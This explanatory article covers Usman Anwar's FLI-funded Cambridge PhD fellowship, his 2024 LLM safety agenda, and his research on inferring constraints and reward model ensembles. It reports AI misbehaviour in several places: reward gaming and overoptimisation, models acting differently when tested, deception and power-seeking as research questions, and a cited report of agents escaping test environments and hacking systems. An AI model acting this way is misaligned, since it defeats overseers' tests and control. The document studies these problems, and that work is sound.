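# Usman Anwar's Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship at Cambridge: the award and the research it supported

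## The fellowship: who paid, for what, and on what terms

Usman Anwar is a PhD student at the University of Cambridge who works on AI safety. In 2022 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American nonprofit, chose him as one of the first eight holders of the Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship in AI Existential Safety. The fellowship supports doctoral students who study how AI might cause human extinction or a comparable disaster, and how to prevent it. It is named after the programmer whose gift funds it. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy paid half the cost of Anwar's fellowship. His largest work from the fellowship years is a 2024 agenda of 18 open problems in the safety of large language models, written with 41 co-authors. Most of his other work from those years is on how AI systems can learn rules and preferences from people, and on what goes on inside trained models.

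### The institute and Buterin's gift

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was founded in 2014, and its president is the physicist Max Tegmark. Besides giving grants, it advises governments, runs a podcast and publishes open letters. Its *2023 Annual Report* (2025) records over 33,000 signatures on the March 2023 letter calling for a pause in advanced AI development. FLI has given grants for AI safety since soon after its founding, when Elon Musk provided the seed money for a first academic programme.

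For years, FLI was a small organization. Its contributions rose from $481,825 in 2020 to $670,530,459 in 2021, according to ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* page, which takes its figures from American tax filings.

Nearly all of that came in cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Other people had given Buterin novelty coins worth a fortune. According to Fortune (2021), the pseudonymous founder of one of them, Shiba Inu, claimed to have given him half of all the coins in August 2020, reasoning that the coin would thrive as long as Buterin did not sell. In May 2021 Buterin donated a tenth of the available Shiba Inu coins to Covid relief in India, and the price fell by a third. He made the gift to FLI the same year.

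Coins like these are hard to sell at their market price, since selling them pushes the price down. FLI reported losing about $124 million on asset sales in 2021 and $90 million in 2022, probably in large part on the donated coins. It still ended 2021 with $537 million in net assets.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) calls Buterin's gift "unconditional" on its *Finances* page and explains that part of it serves as an endowment. Buterin is FLI's largest donor by far but has no formal or informal role in its decisions. The fellowship's name therefore indicates the source of the money, and Buterin does not choose the fellows.

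In a 2021 podcast episode, Tegmark and the Future of Life Institute's grants team announced that the money would fund a multi-year, $25 million grants programme for researchers in AI existential safety. The Buterin fellowships, one for PhD students and one for postdoctoral researchers, were the programme's first awards.

### What FLI counts as AI existential safety research

The fellowship covers a narrower field than AI safety in general. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) defines this field on its programme page, *Technical PhD Fellowships*, in terms of existential catastrophe, meaning one that "permanently and drastically" curtails humanity's potential. Extinction is the clearest example.

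Qualifying research includes analysis of the most probable ways AI could cause such a catastrophe, and of which kinds of research would make one less likely. FLI's examples include outlining a set of technical problems and arguing that solving them would lower the risk, or arguing that an existing set of such problems is misguided. Another example is specifying properties of AI systems that raise or lower the odds of catastrophe and finding ways to measure them.

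Technical research qualifies too, if its success could help bring the risk down to extremely low levels. Here FLI has in mind, among other things:

- interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained system, so far as it helps to predict dangerous behaviour in situations unlike those of training;
- objectives that give a system no incentive to deceive its overseers or to pile up resources;
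- formal tools for analysing advanced AI;
- defences against cyberattacks on AI technology.

Research on keeping self-driving cars from colliding, or on removing racial bias from software that predicts reoffending, does not qualify by itself. FLI calls such work valuable but beyond the scope of the fellowship. It also excludes research that simply makes AI more capable, such as better generative models. Either kind of work can qualify, however, if it is part of a coherent plan to generalise it and apply it to existential risk.

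That exception makes the definition quite flexible. A method for learning which rules a careful driver follows would not qualify if it applied only to cars, but it could if its inventor had a serious plan for extending it to much more powerful systems. So readers cannot tell from a paper alone whether it qualifies. The 2024 agenda is an easier case, because a list of technical problems with an argument for solving them is almost word for word FLI's first example.

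### From the call to the award

*FLI October 2021 Newsletter* (Gilgallon, 2021) announced the fellowships, with a deadline of 29 October 2021 for PhD applicants and a week later for postdoctoral applicants. FLI put no geographic limits on applicants or host universities. The PhD award was open to people starting a doctorate in 2022 and to existing students who would otherwise have no funding for this kind of research.

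FLI received almost 100 applications for the two awards together, from which an external panel of 25 academics chose eight PhD fellows and one postdoctoral fellow. *FLI July 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022), published on 1 August, introduced the winners. Four of the PhD fellows were at Berkeley, and there was one each at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ETH Zurich and the Max Planck Institute. Anwar was the only one at a British university. The postdoctoral fellow, Nisan Stiennon, worked at Berkeley on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of what it means for something to pursue goals.

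Jones gave Anwar's topics as "inverse constrained reinforcement learning, impact regularizers, and distribution generalization". Inverse constrained reinforcement learning means inferring the rules a person follows by watching them perform a task. An impact regularizer is a penalty that discourages a system from changing its surroundings more than the task requires. Distribution generalization concerns how a system behaves in situations unlike those it trained on. Anwar had co-written a conference paper on the first topic in 2021, before the award, so at least part of the plan continued earlier work.

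### Krueger's group at Cambridge

Anwar's supervisor is David Krueger, whom the Future of Life Institute (FLI) lists in its directory of researchers as an assistant professor at Cambridge. In his FLI profile, *David Krueger*, he says he entered the field because he was worried about advanced AI, particularly existential risk. He thinks technical research may play an important part but probably not a decisive one, because the problem is one of global coordination, and for that reason his interests include governance.

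Much of the vocabulary in Anwar's research comes from Krueger's technical interests. Krueger works on alignment, which in the 2024 agenda means getting a system to try to behave as its developer intends. The systems he studies include large foundation models, such as large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Krueger asks whether foundation models could come to act like agents with aims, even though nobody trained them to be agents.

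Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to earn a high numerical reward. People can rarely write down a reward that captures what they want, so one approach is to train a separate network, called a reward model, on human judgements. It scores the system's outputs, and the score serves as the reward. Krueger counted this among the most promising approaches to alignment in the short term, but had two reservations. The reward model has to judge well in situations that the people who trained it never saw. The method also still relies on reinforcement learning, which may push a system towards instrumental goals, meaning goals that are useful whatever the task is. Krueger's example is a recommendation system that learns to manipulate its users.

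### What the award was worth

The published terms for the 2022 class offered five years of PhD funding, with a possible extension. At a university in the United States, Britain or Canada, the annual funding covered tuition, fees and a stipend of up to $40,000, plus $10,000 for research expenses such as travel and computing. Fellows were also invited to workshops with other researchers in the field. The PhD terms that Jones printed do not require a satisfactory progress report each year, as the postdoctoral award did, or tie the money to particular papers or results.

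While he was a Buterin fellow, Anwar also held Open Philanthropy's fellowship for PhD students in machine learning, as part of its 2022 class. Open Philanthropy's page for that class, *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, marks him as one of five members who were also Buterin fellows. (The page calls them "Postdoctoral" fellows, evidently by mistake.) The two organisations split the funding for these five equally, and nothing in the published terms suggests that holding both awards doubled their pay.

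Neither funder has published what it spent on Anwar. The terms do allow a ceiling, on the assumption that the joint award followed FLI's rates:

| Item | Per year | Over five years | FLI's half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stipend | up to $40,000 | up to $200,000 | up to $100,000 |
| Research expenses | $10,000 | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| Total before tuition | up to $50,000 | up to $250,000 | up to $125,000 |
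| Tuition and fees | in full | in full | half |

FLI's share over five years would therefore be at most $125,000 plus half the tuition. This figure is calculated from the published terms, not taken from a reported payment, and an extension would raise it. The 2022 wording is also somewhat ambiguous, because the $40,000 could be a cap on tuition and stipend together. The current programme page lists tuition separately from a $40,000 stipend, which suggests that the $40,000 did not include tuition.

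Open Philanthropy put the cost of its 2022 class at about $1,840,000 over five years for eleven fellows, or about $167,000 each. This average indicates only the order of magnitude of any one fellow's funding, because one of the eleven was already in the fifth year of a PhD, and it is unclear whether the total includes the full cost of the five shared fellows or half of it.

The Future of Life Institute's *2022 Annual Report* (2023) repeats the commitment to tuition, a "generous stipend" and a research fund, but gives no amount. It lists a $1,000,000 grant to the University of Cambridge, but that went to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a separate research centre, and is unrelated to Anwar's fellowship. The institute's *Statements of Financial Position* give only a single total, $372.7 million, for grants to charitable organisations in 2022.

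One payment in the tax filings looks relevant. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute* page, a commercial digest of those filings, lists $161,865 from FLI to the Good Ventures Foundation for an "AI fellowship program supporting promising machine learning researchers". That wording nearly matches Open Philanthropy's description of its fellowship, and Good Ventures lists the previous year's class of that fellowship on its website. The most likely explanation is that Open Philanthropy's side paid the fellows it shared with FLI, and FLI reimbursed part of the cost.

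Kindora dates the payment to 2025, which is almost certainly wrong. It gives the same year for a $1,113,685 biodiversity grant that appears in FLI's 2022 report. The yearly counts and totals on Grantable's *Future of Life Institute* page, another digest of the filings, also point to 2022. Divided among five fellows, the payment comes to about $32,400 each. Half of one year's stipend and research money is $25,000, so the payment would fit a single year if it also included some tuition. If it was a first instalment, there should be others, but Kindora lists no later payment to Good Ventures. FLI may have paid its share by another route after that. The filing does not name any fellows, so it does not show how much went to Anwar.

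### The employment pledge and the pause

FLI has added a condition to the fellowship since Anwar accepted it. The condition appears on the programme page for the round that closed on 21 November 2025, but not in the 2022 terms or in the call that the account mmfli posted on the Effective Altruism Forum for the round that closed in November 2023.

New fellows must now confirm that they know FLI's view of working at companies that are racing to build artificial general intelligence or superintelligence (AI that matches or far exceeds human ability in all areas) and are not pushing for strong, binding regulation. FLI names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. A fellow who joins such a company within two years of finishing the fellowship agrees to donate half of all gross pay each month, including bonuses and stock options, to a charity acceptable to both the fellow and FLI. The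 text gives no end date for the donations.

FLI's stated reason is that it wants a research community "free from financial conflicts of interest". A student who hopes for a very well-paid job at one of these companies has a motive to go easy on them, and halving the pay weakens that motive. The policy also matches FLI's own practice of taking no donations from AI companies. But the pledge also rests on a much more contestable claim, that moving from the fellowship to such a company is "a net negative for humanity", even when the job is on a safety team.

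People who work on safety inside these companies presumably disagree. They can argue that somebody has to test and correct the most advanced systems, that the companies are where those systems are, and that the pledge therefore makes some of the most useful jobs expensive for a fellow to take. FLI would answer that a safety team lends respectability and talent to a race that ought not to be happening. The two sides disagree about whether such teams change what the companies do or mainly help them do it. The programme page states FLI's assessment and asks the fellow to acknowledge it, but offers no evidence either way. The pledge does not ban fellows from taking these jobs, and a fellow who takes one keeps the other half of the money.

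Nothing suggests that any of this binds Anwar. The pledge is a condition for people accepting a fellowship now, and he accepted his fellowship three years before the round in which the pledge appears.

The programme has shrunk since its first year. FLI lists eight PhD fellows for 2022, three for 2023, two for 2024 and two for 2025. It took no applications in the autumn of 2026, describing this as a pause to reflect on the programme and reassess its direction, and gave no date for a return. The same notice was still on the page for the sister award, the *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships*, in late October 2026. The pause affects only new applicants; FLI had promised existing fellows support throughout their studies.

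### Where Anwar's PhD stands

In its write-up of the 2022 class, Open Philanthropy described three of the other shared fellows as "incoming" students but Anwar as a PhD student at Cambridge. He may therefore have enrolled before the award, though neither funder gives a starting date.

As of April 2026, Anwar described himself as a final-year student in Cambridge's Computational and Biological Learning lab, funded by both fellowships. He still named Krueger as his supervisor, so Krueger's reported move to Montreal had not ended the arrangement. He had moved on from the three topics of 2022 and described his recent focus as chain-of-thought monitorability, or whether an overseer can tell what a model is doing by reading the reasoning it writes before answering. Both fellowships allowed such a change. FLI asked for work on AI existential safety but did not hold fellows to a project, and Open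 Philanthropy gave its fellows a "broad mandate" to decide which research was most valuable.

Anwar was also inviting suggestions for what to do after the PhD. If the fellowship began paying in autumn 2022 and he finishes in 2026, he will have used four of its five years, and the most FLI would pay for its half drops to $100,000 plus half the tuition.

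## The 2024 agenda on the safety of large language models

On 15 April 2024, Anwar (2024) and 41 co-authors posted *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, an agenda of problems for other researchers to solve. It describes 18 challenges and divides them into 214 numbered questions.

### How it came about

David Krueger, Anwar's supervisor and the last of the paper's 42 authors, writes that Anwar "conceived and led the project" and did a large part of the research, writing and editing. His account appears in the post that introduced the agenda to the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI alignment (Krueger and Anwar, 2024). The author list marks 14 people as major contributors, and the senior authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning.

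The post, dated 6 June 2024, describes Anwar as a second-year PhD student, so he probably started in the 2022–23 academic year. That is about when the fellowship could begin paying him, so the work on the agenda almost certainly took place during the award period.

Anwar co-wrote the agenda with three other members of the first class of eight Buterin PhD fellows, Stephen Casper, Erik Jenner and Alexander Pan. Another major contributor, Ekdeep Singh Lubana, is on the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) list of postdoctoral fellows for 2024. These connections don't mean that FLI commissioned the agenda, and the acknowledgements list thirty people by name but no funder.

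The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* accepted Anwar's paper on 2 September 2024 and published it on 17 September. In its notice of acceptance, TMLR (2024) gave the paper a Survey Certification and an Expert Certification.

### What it is for

Krueger and Anwar aimed the agenda at first-year PhD students new to LLM safety, and many of its questions are roughly thesis-sized. They also hoped to spread junior safety researchers across more topics, because they thought too many were working on a few, such as interpreting the internals of models, while other problems were neglected.

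Anwar and colleagues also use the agenda to argue that safety and alignment are "ripe fields" for academics. They are responding to a belief, which many academics formed after the success of LLMs, that important machine learning research needs enormous resources and that universities can no longer do it. Their argument is most convincing for theory and for experiments on small models, which cost little, and less convincing for work on the strongest models. They point out that companies offer the strongest models only as a paid service, which limits independent testing, and that the cost of LLM research may make academics more dependent on industry money.

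The title separates alignment, safety and assurance. Alignment concerns only what a system tries to do, so an aligned system can still be incompetent. Safety is broader. A system is safe to the extent that it is unlikely to contribute to unplanned harm, which depends on its users and surroundings as well as its aims. Assurance is any way of providing evidence that a system is safe or aligned. A model might be safe without anyone being able to show it, and most of the agenda is about this problem.

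### The 18 challenges

Seven of the challenges concern scientific understanding. Engineers can vouch for bridges and aircraft because they understand the physics, and the authors want something comparable for LLMs. These are the things they think researchers need to understand:

- how models learn from their prompts;
- what models can and cannot do;
- how abilities change as models grow;
- how models reason;
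- what new risks come with agents, meaning LLMs that take actions with some independence;
- whether agents that are safe alone remain safe in groups;
- how much performance a developer has to give up for safety.

The second of these is hard because a model can fail a test for several reasons. It may lack the ability, it may not have picked up on what the tester wanted, or safety training may have suppressed an ability that is still there. Its abilities may also vary in ways that a person's do not. GPT-4 counted much less accurately when the right answer was an uncommon number such as 83 than when it was 100. One remedy that Anwar and colleagues discuss is to define a capability as f|_A ≈ g, where f is the model, g is the ideal function (say, addition), and A is the set of inputs on which the model reliably matches it (say, the integers). An ordinary benchmark tests only some of the inputs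 in A, so showing that the formula holds for all of them requires additional mathematics.

Six challenges concern the methods developers use. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, teaches models to imitate huge collections of text, including the harmful parts. Finetuning, the later stage meant to correct this, tends to hide harmful abilities instead of removing them. Evaluations can mislead, and so can explanations of a model's behaviour. The last two challenges are security problems. Attackers can manipulate a model through the text it receives or tamper with the data it learns from.

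The remaining five are sociotechnical, meaning they involve society as much as software. They cover whose values a model should reflect, deliberate misuse, untrustworthy systems that people rely on too much, economic disruption, and governance. Governance accounts for 34 of the 214 questions.

### In-context learning

The agenda's first challenge is in-context learning, which Anwar later studied in experiments. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt without any change to its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. For example, a user might give a model three sentences with their translations and ask it to translate a fourth. In a more striking case that the authors cite, Google's Gemini 1.5 used teaching material in the prompt to learn to translate English into Kalamang, a language new to it, which might take a person several weeks.

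In-context learning complicates safety assurance. Testers examine a model under a set of prompts, but a later prompt can teach it something they never saw, without changing its weights. If nobody knows how in-context learning works, it is hard to predict which new abilities a prompt might bring out or which safeguards it might defeat.

There are two main explanations of in-context learning. The first is that it is sophisticated pattern-matching. During training the model stores many heuristics, and the examples in the prompt help select the right one. Given "France, Paris; Japan, Tokyo; Kenya", the model answers "Nairobi" because the examples match the relation between a country and its capital, which appeared many times in its training data. Anwar and colleagues consider this explanation incomplete because such theories cover learning from examples, but not how models learn from feedback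 during a conversation or how they sometimes learn tasks that seem new. Some of these theories also assume training data much simpler than real language.

The rival explanation is that the network has learned to run a learning algorithm of its own. Researchers call this mesa-optimisation: one optimiser (the training process) produces another inside the model, possibly with its own objective. The standard test case is linear regression. The prompt contains pairs of inputs and outputs, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), that follow some hidden rule y = w·x, and the model has to predict the output for a new x. An ordinary program could find w by gradient descent. It starts from a guess, measures the total squared error

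L(w) = ½ Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

and repeatedly moves the guess a small step η in the direction that reduces the error:

w ← w − η Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

A transformer, the type of network behind most LLMs, can carry out something like these steps as the prompt passes through its layers. The changing guess is held in the network's temporary activity, while its weights stay the same. The agenda cites a proof that the same method can fit a small neural network, using two transformer layers for each step. It also cites evidence that a single transformer can apply different learning algorithms depending on the task in the prompt.

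These results show that transformers can learn in this way, but the evidence comes mostly from toy problems, and it is unclear whether an LLM trained on ordinary text does so. Even for linear regression, researchers disagree about which algorithm transformers use. Some find gradient descent, while others find a faster procedure resembling Newton's method.

The answer matters for safety work. If in-context learning is retrieval, careful study of the training data should reveal much about what a prompt can elicit. If the model contains a general learner, the training data is a much weaker guide, and researchers would also want to know what objective that learner optimizes. In-context learning could easily be a mixture of the two, in proportions that depend on the task.

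A third line of work concerns what prompting could make a model do in principle. Researchers have constructed a fairly small transformer that can approximate any continuous function, given the right prompt. No amount of safety training could rule out bad behaviour in such a model. But its weights were set by hand and it needs unrealistically long prompts, so it is weak evidence about the models people actually use.

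The challenge ends with eight questions. They include whether either explanation can account for everything LLMs do in context, which algorithms transformers can run, and which features of text make in-context learning appear. Another is what test problems would be simple enough to analyse but closer to language than linear regression is. A further question is how training choices affect in-context learning, with the aim of strengthening or weakening it. There are already some clues to this. In larger models, the prompt more readily overrides what was learned in training, while training to follow instructions has the opposite effect. The agenda's website lists only seven of the questions, omitting the one about what prompting can achieve in principle.

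### Does it count as existential safety research?

Krueger and Anwar said on the Alignment Forum that the agenda is "not focused on AI existential safety", although it appears to match FLI's first example of qualifying research. The agenda covers only challenges that were imminent and relatively undisputed. For more speculative dangers, it refers readers to other works, one of them co-written by Krueger.

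The first example in the Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023) has two parts: problems, and arguments that solving them would reduce existential risk. The agenda describes many problems, but its aim is to show that they matter for the safety of LLMs in general, which is a weaker claim. Some of the challenges, such as biased outputs or job losses, are also close to the harms that FLI excludes by default. On a strict reading of the definition, the agenda as a whole does not qualify.

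Some of the agenda's individual questions clearly fit FLI's definition, such as how to measure an agent's tendency to deceive, seek power or preserve itself, and why such tendencies arise. FLI also accepts arguments that existing sets of problems are misguided, and Krueger and Anwar make a similar argument about interpretability. They think the Alignment Forum is too optimistic about it, because AI systems may not share human concepts and may then be impossible to interpret even with the best tools.

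Krueger has himself come close to making the missing argument. In *Sociotechnical AI safety*, a talk on existential safety, Krueger (2023) emphasised that safety is expensive and that many of the trade-offs are about assurance, or knowing that a system is safe. If that is right, people who cannot assure a chatbot have little hope of assuring a far more powerful system, and work on the first problem is practice for the second. How much would carry over is uncertain. A very capable system might behave well because it recognises that it is being tested, which is less of a worry with a weak system.

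The generous reading seems right for much of the agenda, including the questions on agents and on measuring capabilities, but it is a stretch for a question like who owns the data that an LLM creates. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) never had to settle the matter, because it did not tie the money to particular papers. Its list of results from the fellowship includes an earlier survey of learning from human feedback by Casper, Chen, Anwar and others, but not the agenda. The omission means little, because the list is patchy and has no entries under Jenner's or Pan's name.

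There is also no sign that FLI steered the agenda's contents. The agenda leaves out AI systems whose safety can be proved mathematically, which FLI's president, Max Tegmark, had promoted in a 2023 paper. It leaves out agent foundations too, the field of FLI's first postdoctoral fellow.

### Limits and an objection

Anwar and colleagues acknowledge other gaps. The agenda covers only LLMs, so it omits recommendation systems, robots and models for biology. The governance chapter is mostly about the United States, Europe and China. Putting the sociotechnical challenges in a separate chapter made the document easier to navigate, but they concede that this hides how closely those challenges are connected to the technical ones. They also expected parts of the agenda to become outdated, because some challenges might disappear as models improved and others might change form.

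On the Alignment Forum, one commenter liked the agenda overall but objected to the phrase "safety-performance trade-offs". The commenter considered it better than the older term "alignment tax" but thought it shared one of that term's main faults. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* page defines the tax as the extra cost of building an aligned system rather than an unaligned one. Both phrases can suggest that a developer who gives up enough performance will get a safe system.

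The commenter preferred something like a trade-off between performance and a "lower bound on risk". In this framing, a less capable system has a lower minimum risk, but a careless developer can still end up far above that minimum. The commenter did not expect the phrase to do harm in near-term work on LLMs, but worried that most people in governance would pick it up without reading the caveats.

Krueger called this a "really interesting point". He had introduced the term in slides that gave a paperweight as an example of an "AI system" with maximum safety. He still thought the term was acceptable, but hoped for a better one. The objection also partly applies to the agenda, since one of its questions is whether developers have useful "knobs" for trading safety against performance, which is the picture the commenter wanted to avoid. But the same chapter also includes the question of whether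 the trade-offs are fundamental or whether better methods could remove them.

### Two judgements, two years on

In 2024 Anwar and colleagues found the reasoning of even the largest LLMs "deficient in many ways". They left open whether the deficiencies were fundamental. They wrote that larger models might solve harder and harder problems, or that progress might reach a limit.

AI has not hit a ceiling so far, at least in mathematics. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart (The Decoder, "OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...", May 2026). In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s, according to Scott Aaronson ("I've been drinking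 wine in my kitchen", November 2026).

The agenda already gave some reason to think this was possible. A transformer that has to answer in a single pass cannot solve some simple problems, such as checking whether a path connects two points in a network. If it can write down intermediate steps, and the number of steps grows polynomially with the size of the input, it can in principle solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Developers have since trained models to reason at length before they answer, so the single-pass limits matter much less than they seemed to.

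The agenda's questions about mechanism have held up better than its judgement about ability. One of its open questions is whether training on written reasoning makes a model reason better in general or just gives it better heuristics, and a famous proof does not settle that. Performance is also still uneven. In "How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?", Epoch AI (November 2026) found that none of six recent models met the standard it expects of its own employees on any task drawn from its work. This fits the earlier point about the different shape of machine abilities.

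The agenda's second judgement was that governance hardly existed, with concrete and comprehensive proposals "absent" and companies' safety policies voluntary. The European Union has now gone much further. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, "The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...", August 2026).

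It is still unclear whether the powers work. Reuters (December 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts such testing outside the law, according to The Next Web's "EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports" (October 2026). So it would be wrong to repeat the 2024 judgement for Europe, but it is too early to call the problem solved.

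The 2024 agenda described early signs that the US government might regulate AI actively, which would have made it easier to agree on international rules. But in November 2026 President Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, "Trump warns against robust regulations...", November 2026).

### Later agendas

Other researchers have since written agendas that cover some of the same topics. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) addresses the shortage of technical tools for regulators, who often lack the information to know when to intervene or whether intervening would work. Ben Bucknall had commented on a draft of Anwar's agenda.

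The 2024 agenda is more loosely linked to its best-known successor, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Maharaj and colleagues, 2025), which had a new edition in 2026. Bengio, Tegan Maharaj and Casper co-wrote both the agenda and the 2025 Consensus. This overlap makes some influence plausible, but it is weak evidence because people like Bengio contribute to many such documents.

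The two documents are also organised differently. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025) is divided into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling them afterwards. It has no separate part for scientific understanding, the largest category in Anwar's agenda, but it has a heading for the risk of losing control of AI, which is much closer to the purpose of the Buterin fellowship.

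## Research on learning rules and preferences from people

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) is the 2021 conference paper behind the first of Anwar's award topics, inferring rules from behaviour. Anwar and Shehryar Malik, both then at Information Technology University in Lahore, contributed equally to it. At Cambridge, Anwar also worked on people's judgements of which answers are better, a different kind of evidence about what they want.

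### Inferring rules from demonstrations

Designers can often write down a task's main goal but not everything a system must avoid. A reward for short car journeys, for example, leaves out traffic laws and the safety of passers-by.

Anwar and colleagues illustrate their solution with two bridges. An agent earns more reward the faster it reaches its goal, and the lower bridge is the quicker route. In the real world, a lion sits on that bridge, so an expert takes the upper one. The agent trains in a simulator that has no lion. But the designers know the reward and can see that the expert gave some of it up, most likely because of a rule against using the lower bridge.

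To make this precise, the method assumes that the expert's chance of taking a route τ grows exponentially with its reward r(τ), provided that the rules allow it. The likelihood of the demonstrations D, given a set of forbidden actions C, is then

p(D | C) = ∏ exp(β r(τᵢ)) · 1_C(τᵢ) / Z_C

Here 1_C(τ) is 1 if the route breaks no rule in C and 0 if it does. The number β describes how consistently the expert pursues reward, and Z_C is the sum of exp(β r(τ)) over all permitted routes. The likelihood is zero if C forbids something the expert did. Adding a rule against a route the expert never took raises the likelihood because it shrinks Z_C, and the effect is larger if that route had a high reward.

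Suppose the lower bridge is worth 2, the upper bridge is worth 1, and β is 1. Without any rule, the expert would choose the upper bridge 27% of the time, and the chance of choosing it ten times in a row would be about two in a million. If a rule forbids the lower bridge, the expert is certain to choose the upper bridge all ten times.

On its own, the formula favours forbidding everything the expert didn't happen to do. To correct this, the method adds a penalty that favours the smallest set of rules that explains the behaviour.

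An earlier method by Scobee and Sastry added forbidden actions one at a time, which is impractical for a robot with continuous movements. Anwar and Malik's method instead trains a neural network, ζ, to estimate how permissible each action is in each situation, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training alternates between two steps:

1. An agent learns to earn as much reward as it can while avoiding what ζ currently forbids.
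2. The network's weights change so that ζ rates the expert's routes as more permissible and the agent's routes as less so.

The second step follows the gradient

∇L = (average of ∇ log ζ over the expert's routes) − (average of ∇ log ζ over the agent's routes)

which reaches zero when the two averages match. If the agent finds a profitable shortcut that the expert never uses, ζ comes to forbid it, and the agent has to look for another route. Retraining the agent is slow, so the method reuses its old routes for several updates of ζ. It reweights them to correct for the change in the rules, and stops when the old and new behaviour have drifted too far apart.

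In one test, an agent earned 3 points whenever it moved onto certain tiles of a track. It was supposed to go round the track, but without constraints it moved back and forth on a single tile and outscored the expert. Agents trained with the learned constraints matched the expert's performance. The method also worked on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant, which had to learn not to go backwards past a certain line. A rival method based on imitation did equally well on all three tasks.

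The difference appeared when the researchers transferred the Ant's rules to two other robots, a simple one rewarded for moving in a circle and an Ant with two legs disabled. Only the new method's rules let both reach expert level. The rival method's rules prevented every violation but forbade so much that the robots earned less reward than robots trained without any constraints.

This is good evidence that the method had learned a rule, though a very simple one, and not just a behavior specific to the Ant. For the circling robot, the researchers also retrained ζ on the Ant's position alone, because the two robots had little else in common. That gave the network a large hint about what mattered.

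### The Bayesian version

The 2021 method produces a single best guess at the rules. Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022), in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with a probability distribution over possible rules:

p(C, λ | D) ∝ p(D | C, λ) · p(C, λ)

The last term is the belief before seeing any demonstrations, and λ is the size of the penalty for breaking a rule. If there were a third bridge that the expert never had a reason to approach, the distribution could show that the demonstrations don't settle whether crossing it is allowed. A designer could then ask for a demonstration near that bridge, or train the agent to avoid it for now. The Bayesian method can also learn from partial demonstrations and imperfect demonstrators, and it can handle environments with randomness. The same three researchers presented an early version at a workshop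 in 2021, so this idea also predates the award.

Liu, Xu and colleagues explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that the main limitation of the Bayesian method is that it works mostly where the possible situations form a finite list. Later researchers extended it to continuous environments. Others dealt with limits of the 2021 method, which handled only absolute rules and needed a simulator. Liu and colleagues also describe a 2024 method that produces a rule at least as strict as the true one, at a confidence level the designer chooses. This method can also indicate when there are enough demonstrations.

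*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 conference paper, raises the more basic question of whether ordinary methods for inferring rewards could also account for constraints, which would avoid a complicated training loop. The transfer results are probably the best argument for keeping rewards and constraints separate, since a separate rule can be reused on a robot with a different task.

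### Reward model ensembles

The reward models used to train LLMs usually learn from people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Training an LLM against a reward model can lead to overoptimisation, where beyond some point the LLM's score keeps rising while the true quality of its answers falls, because it has learned to produce answers that the reward model overrates.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar, Robert Kirk and Krueger tested whether several reward models are harder to exploit than one. The paper appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2024.

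Measuring true quality with people is expensive, so the authors followed a design by Gao and colleagues in which a much larger "gold" reward model stands in for human judgement. Their gold model, with 7 billion parameters, labelled pairs of answers, and they used those labels to train smaller reward models of 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. They trained the LLM against the small models only, then scored the results with the gold model. In half of the set-up they also flipped 25% of the labels, because human annotators typically agree with one another only 60–75% of the time.

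An ensemble normally had five reward models. They had the same pretrained starting point and the same training data, and differed only in the order of the data and the random initial values of the final layer. The authors compared three ways of combining the scores R₁ to R_k:

- the mean;
- the worst-case rule, which takes the lowest score;
- the uncertainty-weighted rule, which takes the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores (this λ sets how heavily disagreement counts).

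Suppose three reward models score answer A at 9, 8 and 1, and answer B at 5, 5 and 5. The variance for A is (3² + 2² + 5²)/3, or about 12.7, so with λ = 0.1 the penalty is about 1.3.

| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6 | 5 | A |
| Worst case | 1 | 5 | B |
| Uncertainty-weighted, λ = 0.1 | about 4.7 | 5 | B |

With the mean, high scores from two models can outweigh a low score from the third. The other rules count the disagreement against A. That may be a mistake, since A could be an excellent answer that one model scored too low. The worst-case rule in particular can sacrifice quality by being too cautious.

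The researchers optimised against these scores in two ways. The first was best-of-n sampling, in which the LLM generates n answers and the reward models pick one, with n as high as 12,500. This leaves the LLM unchanged. The second was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that modifies the LLM, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

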